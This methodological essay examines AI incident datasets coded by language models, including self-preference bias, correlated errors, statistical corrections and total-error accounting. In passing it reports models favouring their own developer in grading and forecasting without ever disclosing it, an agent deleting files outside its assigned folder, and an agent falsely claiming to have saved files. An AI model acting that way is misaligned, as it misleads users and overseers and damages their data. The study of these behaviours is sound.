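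In the same study, the models that scored the answers did not favour their own companies, although they came from the same seven companies and their prompt named the company in the story. Scoring against a rubric is more like incident coding than advising a user is, so a detailed codebook may suppress the bias. But these models rated how openly an answer discussed a story, not how serious the events were.

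In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in other tasks. When a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. In a grading task, the researchers randomly labelled answers from a single model as the work of four different models, so an unbiased grader would have picked each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's coding agent picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent favoured answers labelled GPT-4o on one of the two sets of questions.

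In 1,000 runs, neither agent told the user about a possible bias or said that it had used the labels. So the explanations that the MIT tracker and AIM store with their decisions are unlikely to reveal favouritism, even if it affected the labels.

Such a bias would distort comparisons between Claude and rival products more than the overall total. Suppose 300 posts about Claude and 300 about rivals all deserve a 5. The coder wrongly gives a 4 to 10% of the posts about rivals and 20% of those about Claude, so the dataset records 270 incidents for the rivals and 240 for Claude. The extra leniency lowers the total by less than 6%, but Claude appears to have 11% fewer incidents than its rivals when the true numbers are equal. The bias would also have little effect on the trend as long as Claude's share of the posts stayed the same. If that share grew, the leniency would hide part of any rise in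 incidents.

### Three models that agree

Ansari and colleagues recommend using models from several developers to protect against favouritism. If each model is biased towards its own developer, the biases partly cancel. A mixed panel does much less to correct mistakes that all the models make.

Suppose three models each label reports as "incident" or "not an incident", and each mislabels 10% of them. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, 6% of reports mislead all three models, and the remaining errors are independent.

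| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A single model is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| All three agree but are wrong, as a share of unanimous labels | 0.1% | 6.8% |

A unanimous label is wrong about once in 700 reports if errors are independent, but about once in 15 if they are mostly shared. The labels alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

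Real models are probably somewhere in between. Awuni and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves, and Kohli (2026), who found that correlated errors reduce the benefit of a mixed panel. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the four judges together matched the agreed verdict of two people on only 57.1% of answer pairs, compared with 42.1% for always choosing the most common verdict. The judges came from four developers but were evidently no substitute for human labels there. However, they were older open models, and the people themselves often disagreed.

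Two results from the incident datasets hint that different models may make the same coding mistakes. The four models that scored below chance on EU risk level in MIT's pilot came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the unclear codebook may have misled them all. At the Observatory, averaging Opus 4.6's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 brought no improvement, although averaging should help when two coders are equally good and their errors are unrelated. Either GPT-5.4 was a clearly weaker coder or the two models made many of the same mistakes, and 52 posts are too few to tell which.

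### Missing what the agent missed

One of the six Claude deletions happened because an agent followed unchecked links out of its assigned folder. A model that fails to account for such links when deleting files may also miss them when reading about the deletion.

There is no direct evidence on this claim for incident reports. Roytburg and colleagues say many studies have found that models that do well at a task also tend to judge answers to it better. If so, a model that would have made the mistake described in a report is a poor choice to code it. But the reason would be its lack of ability, not its relationship to the model that failed, and another developer's model with the same weakness would code the report equally badly.

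Coding a failure is also usually easier than avoiding one. The agent had to foresee that the folder contained links, but the coder reads an angry user's post about the lost files. Opus 4.6 gave a score of at least 5 to the post about its own false claim to have saved files, so it can recognise some of its own failures.

The claim is more plausible when a case depends on interpretation. Suppose a user writes "fine, clean it up" and the agent takes this as permission to delete a database. A related model may read the words the same way, conclude that the user approved, and score the post 3 instead of 5. An angry comment from the user might not change the score, because the model is prompted to score the behaviour and not the reaction.

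### Reports that AI has written

Finke and Casper cite a 2025 estimate that 9% of online news articles were written at least partly by AI. If the same is true of the articles AIM collects, a story with 15 articles would include one or two such articles on average.

Machine-written text can enter at several other points. A user may post an agent's explanation of its own failure, which Opus 4.6 then summarises for the Observatory's duplicate check. Journalists report the Observatory's total, some of them perhaps with the help of AI. OpenAI's models then label those articles and write an AIM entry, and AIM compares later events with that entry's summary. One model's error can pass through several of these steps before anyone checks it against the original screenshot.

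Some details in AIM's entry on the Observatory's study differ from the study itself. The explanation at the top of the entry is identical to the one the model produced for an article on the Greek site Newsbeast. It counts risks to critical infrastructure and military applications towards the criterion of actual harm to critical infrastructure, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues present military and national infrastructure settings as future dangers. The model's explanation for an article on another Greek site, LiFO, gives the study period as six months instead of five. Either the journalists or the model could have introduced these changes, and the entry doesn't show which.

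AI-written text isn't necessarily less accurate than a hurried journalist's, but the articles in AIM's vote become even less independent if several outlets use similar models to rewrite one agency story.

### Human coders have loyalties too

Replacing the models with people wouldn't remove favouritism. An engineer with shares in an AI company and a campaigner who wants AI regulated both have reasons to read an ambiguous screenshot one way or the other. Finke and Casper answer that people's biases are diverse, while every copy of a model has the same biases. In a team of ten coders, one person's bias affects about a tenth of the posts, whereas a bias in Opus 4.6 could affect every post it scored.

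A model's bias is easier to measure than a human coder's. Researchers can change the company's name in a post and run the model again, whereas a person will remember having read the post before.

The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. Gemini's coding was slightly harsh on Google, and the review that may have relied on Opus 4.6 raised Claude's count. AIM's OpenAI models wrongly classed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident. That error reflects badly on OpenAI, because its agent had prompted the plan. These few cases prove little, but they are a good reason not to adjust the published figures on the assumption that every model favors its maker.

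Whether a model shares a developer with the system it codes is, by itself, a poor guide to its suitability as a coder. A Claude model whose errors did not depend on the product in the post would code Claude's failures better than another developer's model that shared the other coders' mistakes. The important question is whether a coder's errors depend on who developed the product, and researchers can test that.

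### Changing the names and the coder

The simplest test would be for the Observatory to replace "Claude", "Anthropic" and the names of their rivals with neutral words in a few hundred posts, then have Opus 4.6 score both versions. Many of the names are in images, so the researchers would have to edit the screenshots or work from transcripts.

Removing the names from a post may also make it look less credible, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Swapping names avoids this, because only the name changes, from Claude to Gemini. If the score rises after the swap, but not when other companies' models code the same posts, the coder is probably biased in Claude's favor.

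Betley and colleagues' grading task suggests that hiding names can also work as a remedy. When they told the two agents to load only the questions and answers, the bias disappeared in both. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Anthropic's agent but not for OpenAI's. Removing the names before the model sees the post is safer than asking the model to ignore them. But in Ansari and colleagues' study, most of the self-preference remained when the names were hidden, so masking won't remove a bias towards familiar writing.

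To detect that bias, researchers have to compare results from different coders. In this made-up example, a Claude model and a Gemini model score the same posts.

| Average score | Posts about Claude | Posts about Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude model | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemini model | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The Claude model scores posts about Claude 0.8 points lower than posts about Gemini. The Gemini model also scores the Claude posts lower, by 0.4 points, so part of the gap may be due to milder behaviour in those posts rather than favouritism. Only the remaining 0.4 points suggest that a model's developer affects how it scores posts.

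Awuni and colleagues show that the simpler comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families, can mislead badly. By that measure, Qwen appeared strongly biased (0.160) and Yi appeared unbiased (−0.004), but the difference arose because Qwen's answers were better. When the researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge, both families scored 0.076.

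A coder swap doesn't show which model is biased. The 0.4-point difference could mean that the Claude model is lenient towards Claude, that the Gemini model is harsh on Claude, or that the Gemini model is lenient towards Gemini. To find out, the researchers would need labels from people who also read the posts with the names hidden. The researchers would then compare how often each model misses real incidents for each developer's products. They would need about 200 real incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a miss rate of 20% for one developer against 10% for the others.

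That is a lot of expert reading. A sensible first step would be to have a different model code the same items, which needs no experts. The Observatory could have GPT-5.4 score all 895 posts that passed and a sample of those that scored 3 or 4, then publish the differences by company. The OECD could likewise have a non-OpenAI model code AIM's articles about OpenAI and publish the differences.

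## Estimating totals and trends from imperfect labels

Imperfect labels can still give an accurate total if the dataset's makers know how often the model errs and in which direction. They can find out only by having people label a sample, because coding more reports with the same model repeats its errors.

Suppose 5% of incidents are privacy violations. The machine coder labels 90% of them correctly but also gives the label to 5% of all other incidents. The correct labels cover 4.5% of all incidents (90% of 5%) and the wrong ones another 4.75% (5% of 95%), so the measured share is 9.25%. With 1,000 incidents, the 95% interval around that figure is 7.5% to 11.0%. With 100,000 incidents, the interval narrows to 9.1% to 9.4%, but it is still centred on 9.25% instead of the true 5%.

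### Correcting for known error rates

Medical screening tests have the same problem, and in 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the privacy example, this gives (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which is 5%. The first subtraction removes the labels that would appear even if no incident involved privacy. The division allows for the violations that the coder missed.

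For a rare category, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. The formula would give 6.1% if testers had measured that rate as 4%, and 1.5% if they had measured it as 8%. A rate above 9.25% would make the estimate negative. Recall matters much less, since measuring it as 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 5.7%. The error rates also have to come from material like the dataset's own, because a test on clear examples will understate them.

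### Adding a hand-coded sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that needs no separate estimates of recall and false positives. People label a random sample of the reports, and researchers calculate:

corrected share = model's share in all reports + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

A label is 1 if the report describes an incident and 0 if it doesn't. A false positive therefore adds −1 to the sum of differences, and a miss adds +1.

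For example, a model flags 12% of 10,000 reports, and people label 400 of the reports chosen at random. They confirm 28 of the model's flags, reject 20 and find 4 incidents that the model missed. The average difference is (4 − 20) ÷ 400, or −4%, so the corrected share is 8%. Its 95% interval is

8% ± 1.96 × √(0.0584 ÷ 400 + 0.1056 ÷ 10,000)

or about 5.5% to 10.5%. The figure 0.0584 is the variance of the differences in the sample, and 0.1056 is the variance of the model's labels. The method makes no assumptions about the model, because the random sample measures the model's errors directly.

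The 400 human labels alone would have given almost the same estimate. They include 32 incidents, also 8%, with an interval of 5.3% to 10.7%. Adding the model's labels for thousands of other reports narrowed the interval by only 8%, because the model disagreed with people on 24 of the 400 reports, nearly as many as the 32 incidents. The model's labels narrow the interval more when the model makes fewer errors or the category is common, as this table shows for samples of 400.

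| Real share | Disagreements | Interval from human labels alone | Interval with the model | Human labels needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 24 | 5.3% to 10.7% | 5.5% to 10.5% | About 470 |
| 8% | 4 | 5.3% to 10.7% | 6.9% to 9.1% | About 2,300 |
| 50% | 24 | 45.1% to 54.9% | 47.4% to 52.6% | About 1,400 |

A poor model can make the estimate less precise. With 36 false positives in the sample instead of 20, the interval would be 4.9% to 11.1%, wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that depends on their quality. In the main example, the best weight is about 0.55, and the interval shrinks to 6.0% to 10.0%.

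Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. In the sample, people confirmed 58% of the flagged reports as incidents and found incidents in 1.1% of the unflagged ones. Flagged reports make up 12% of the total and unflagged reports 88%, so the real share of incidents is about 7% plus 1%, or 8%.

Model labels that carry no information don't reduce the number of human labels a study needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for that number and warns that researchers who treat model labels as a gold standard will plan samples that are too small.

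*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) presents design-based supervised learning. This method also lets researchers give some reports a higher chance of selection than others, as long as they know each report's chance and none is zero. In the example, people could label 200 of the 1,200 flagged reports and 200 of the 8,800 others. Each labeled report would then represent 6 reports if it was flagged and 44 if it wasn't. If people found 83 false positives and 2 misses, the corrected number would be 1,200 − (83 × 6) + (2 × 44), or 790. The interval would be roughly 6.4% to 9.4%, narrower than before for the same amount of reading.

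The Observatory can't use either method with its existing human labels, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked the 52 test posts by hand, which means the posts had no known chance of selection. MIT's ten labelled incidents are far too few for a useful correction, but MIT could have people label a random 400 of the roughly 1,600 incidents in the AIID. Software can do the calculations for both methods, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes notebooks that demonstrate it.

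### Comparing months and products

A coder's errors distort trends in shares of a total even when its error rates stay constant. Suppose a coder detects 90% of privacy violations and wrongly labels 5% of other failures as privacy violations. If the real share of privacy violations doubled from 5% to 10%, the measured share would rise by only 46%, from 9.25% to 13.5%. If the real share stayed at 5% but the false positive rate rose from 5% to 10%, the measured share would rise slightly more, to 14%.

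Comparisons between products have the same weakness. In the next example, severe incidents are equally common among chatbots and agents, but the coder overrates severity more often for agents.

| | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Real share of severe incidents | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 7% |
| Measured share | 10.8% | 15.3% |

With equal numbers of each product, the coder is about 95% accurate, yet severe incidents appear 42% more common among agents. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that, even at 95% accuracy, errors related to the variables under study can bias the results by any amount. Another model might make severe incidents look more common among chatbots instead. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) therefore describes choosing a model as choosing a particular pattern of errors.

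Researchers can use human labels from each period to estimate how much of a trend is real. The Observatory's count rose 94%, from 158 in June 2026 to 306 in July. If experts read 100 random incidents from each month and judged 80 of June's and 60 of July's to be real, the corrected counts would be 126 and 184, an increase of 45%, with a plausible range of 26% to 68%. These figures ignore missed posts, which would need a separate sample. A bridge sample corrects for a change of coder, but researchers need repeated samples to detect when a coder makes more mistakes because the posts have changed.

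### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such errors change a study's findings. When a researcher's choice of large language model (LLM), prompt or settings leads to a false conclusion, the paper calls it "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it.

One study used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, by running the same statistical test on the human labels and on each set of model labels. It counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

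GPT-4o had the lowest error rate, at 31%, averaged over two situations. When the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The smallest models were wrong about half the time.

These are old models, but the OECD's published method for AIM still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as its filters. The results don't transfer directly, because the tasks concerned subjects such as ideology, humour and hate speech. The rate also ranged from 5% to over 65% across tasks.

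High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, half of the conclusions drawn from some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 were wrong. Agreement between human coders didn't predict the error rate. Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. When there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of hypotheses, and for 70% when the choice was limited to the seven best models.

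Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 remedies. Adding human labels to the model's labels without a correction left false differences in at least 30% of cases. Using only 100 human labels, with no model, reduced this to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that directs people to the texts the model has probably mislabelled, reached the intended 5% with 100 labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false differences, but with both corrections the rate of missed real differences rose by up to 60 percentage points. The lowest overall error rate, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels alone.

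Some of that increase in missed differences comes from accurately reporting uncertainty. Analyses with uncorrected labels detect more real differences partly because they produce more significant results overall, including false positives.

The blog post *Language Model Hacking* accepts the main finding but disputes some of the framing. Many of the hypotheses were artificial, such as comparing texts with and without a certain word, and the word itself may affect the model's label. Results close to the significance threshold change easily under any method, which is a fault of the threshold. The human labels may also be wrong. The post doubts the perfect agreement between coders that the study lists for many tasks, but the study reports that Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which coders disagreed, which explains the agreement. Their tests therefore left out the most ambiguous texts,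 which have to be coded in a real incident dataset.

The post's author was most surprised that design-based supervised learning did worse than human labels alone, because in theory it should usually do better. The post also discusses a study by Yang and colleagues, who found that most studies need around 800 to 1,000 human labels before the method helps. Nobody seems to have explained the gap between theory and practice. Until then, a dataset's makers should publish the estimate from human labels alone beside the corrected one.

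Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a defence against deliberate or accidental tuning. Researchers publish their prompt and analysis plan, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. In one test, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The right answer was presumably none, but some prompts led models to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. In 74% of these cases, the share fell below 3% when the same prompt was used with the next model.

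AI incident datasets have a simpler option, which is to fix the coding method before the incidents happen. If the Observatory published its prompt, model and pass mark before each month began, nobody could suspect it of adjusting them to produce a rise. The coder's existing biases would remain, so the Observatory would still need a hand-coded sample.

### Errors that the correction leaves in place

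A hand-coded sample comes from the reports that a dataset has collected, so it gives no information about incidents that nobody reported or that appeared only in sources the dataset doesn't use. The second group can be large. *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print* (Myers and Caniglia, 2004) compared newspapers from across the United States with the New York Times and the Washington Post. The two national papers together covered fewer than half of the civil disorders of 1968 and 1969 that the wider set of newspapers recorded, and coverage depended on factors such as an event's intensity, its distance and the size of the city.

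Some events get coverage that a text-based dataset can't use. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, followed the Associated Press's plans for covering protests and similar events for a month. Of 65 events, the agency planned to cover 25 with photographs or video but no written story. The paper also cites earlier work by Shaver and others that repeated published conflict studies but replaced their high-quality administrative records with news-based data, and found that most of the original results disappeared.

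Errors in the gold standard are harder to detect, because they can make the corrected estimate look more precise. In the example with 10,000 reports, suppose the human coders had wrongly accepted 10 of the model's 20 false positives. The corrected share would be 10.5% instead of 8%, with an interval of 8.6% to 12.4%. That interval is narrower than the correct one and excludes the true value. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be sensitive to errors in the gold standard. Event data has long had this problem. Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues (2021) note in the supplemental appendix for *Human Rights in Space* that the validation studies they review treat expert coding as the truth and don't systematically account for the experts' uncertainty.

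The correction also doesn't remove merging errors, because it assumes that the units are fixed. It estimates that 800 of the 10,000 reports describe an incident, but those reports could be about 800 incidents or 200. If software has merged two incidents into one entry, an expert can't give that entry a single correct label.

To estimate the number of incidents, people can also count how many of the 10,000 reports describe the same incident as each relevant report in the sample. A report that is one of four about the same incident then counts as a quarter of an incident. If 16 of the 32 relevant reports were the only ones about their incidents and the other 16 each belonged to a group of four, the weighted count for the sample would be 20 incidents. Multiplying by 25 gives about 500 incidents in the full set. Searching for matching reports takes far longer than labelling, and missed matches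 will inflate the estimate.

### Estimating what no database contains

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can be applied to two databases:

estimated total = incidents in A × incidents in B ÷ incidents in both

If A has 400 incidents, B has 300 and 100 are in both, then B contains a quarter of A's incidents. It presumably contains a quarter of all incidents as well, which makes the total 1,200.

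This reasoning assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't make its presence in the other more likely. AIM and the AIID don't meet this condition because both depend largely on the press. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and newspapers report 400 of them. Each database independently picks up 300 of the 400, and 225 are in both. The formula gives 300 × 300 ÷ 225, or 400, which is the number of incidents in the news. It would give the same answer if 10,000 incidents had occurred and newspapers had still reported only 400.

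Stundal and colleagues found such shared gaps when they compared two datasets on attacks on civilians by the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, with records from CINEP, a research centre in Colombia. Both the machine-coded ICEWS and Uppsala's hand-coded event data missed more of CINEP's events in places further from Bogotá. Both also drew many of their events from the same few news agencies, so they weren't independent even though one was coded by machine and the other by hand.

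Missed matches bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If software matched only 150 of the 225 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600. Different definitions have a similar effect, because a near-harm that qualifies for the AIID but not for AIM is counted as an incident that AIM missed. These errors could offset the effect of shared sources and produce a plausible total by accident.

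Cook and colleagues developed a more elaborate multi-source estimator for state repression, using human-coded reports from Agence France-Presse and the Associated Press. Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues evaluated it in *The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias in Machine- and Human-Coded Data*, using simulations with a known number of events. For AI incidents, the more urgent need is a source that doesn't depend on publicity. A company's logs would complement the Observatory's posts well, because a log records that an agent deleted a folder whether or not the user complains on X.

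### Listing all the errors together

Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error to list the errors that can arise between choosing a sample and publishing a result. Althaus, Peyton and Shalmon have applied a total-error approach to event data, as have Demarest and Langer (2019) in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*. Demarest and Langer separate errors of representation, which affect which events are in the data, from errors of measurement, which affect what is recorded about those events. Either kind can be systematic or random.

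The table adapts their framework to AI incidents.

| Step | Errors of representation | Errors of measurement | How to estimate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Incidents that nobody reports | A story that blames a robot for a can that fell | Comparison with court records, company logs or local news |
| Filtering | False positives and misses | A forecast recorded as actual harm | Human labels for accepted and rejected reports |
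| Merging | False splits and false merges | Details of two incidents in one entry | People grouping a sample of reports from scratch |
| Classifying | Incidents on the wrong side of a pass mark | Wrong cause, type of harm or severity | Error rates for each category |
| Analysing | Months that different coders labelled | Guesses in place of missing facts | Repeated samples, and results with and without the guesses |

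A list like this helps a dataset's makers decide where to spend money. In the example, the interval for real incidents runs from 550 to 1,050, if each report concerns a different incident. If the press reports between 30% and 70% of incidents, the true number could be from about 790 to 3,500. Doubling the hand-coded sample to 800 reports would narrow that range only to about 890 to 3,260. The makers would narrow it more by finding out what share of incidents the press reports.

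The largest error can come from a step that gets less attention, such as locating events. Stundal and colleagues cite a comparison by Althaus, Peyton and Shalmon of machine-coded and human-coded events in Nigeria, including protests and suicide bombings. The software failed to identify even the country in roughly 30% to 70% of the reports. A map based on those data could be badly wrong even if the software had classified every event correctly.

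### What a dataset should publish

Each correction needs information that outsiders can't reconstruct from a total. At a minimum, a dataset's makers should publish:

- every report behind each incident, with its date and source, so that others can redo the merging;
- a record of the rejected reports, or a random sample if there are millions, because nobody can estimate misses without them;
- the full prompts, the exact model versions and the dates on which either changed;
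- the model's label for each report, with its probabilities where the model provides them;
- the human labels from before any discussion, and each item's chance of selection;
- recall and false positive rates for each category and period, since one overall accuracy figure can't correct a comparison;
- a 95% interval for each total, with a note of the errors it leaves out.

The model's probabilities are useful because they distinguish a report rated 51% likely to be an incident from one rated 99% likely, even though both get the same label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the probabilities can materially change how much a study gains from its human labels.

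Baumann and colleagues would also have the makers report every combination of model and prompt they tried, including those they abandoned. The Observatory already does this in part for its choice of model, but full results matter most for choices that affect the monthly count.

Datasets should also have a field for source reliability. Ackerman and Pinson (2016), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, looked for guidance on this in the codebooks of datasets similar to their own terrorism data, found that they barely mentioned it, and developed their own scheme for rating sources. With such ratings, a user could recalculate a total without the incidents whose only source is an anonymous screenshot.

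Privacy and copyright limit what some projects can release. The Observatory may be unable to republish users' posts, and the OECD can't redistribute newspaper articles. Both could still publish links or identification numbers with the labels and let outside researchers check the texts under an agreement.

All this would make the published figures at most slightly harder to read. For the 10,000 reports in the example, the makers could write that the model flagged 1,200 and that about 800 reports describe real incidents, with a 95% interval of 600 to 1,000 based on 400 human labels.
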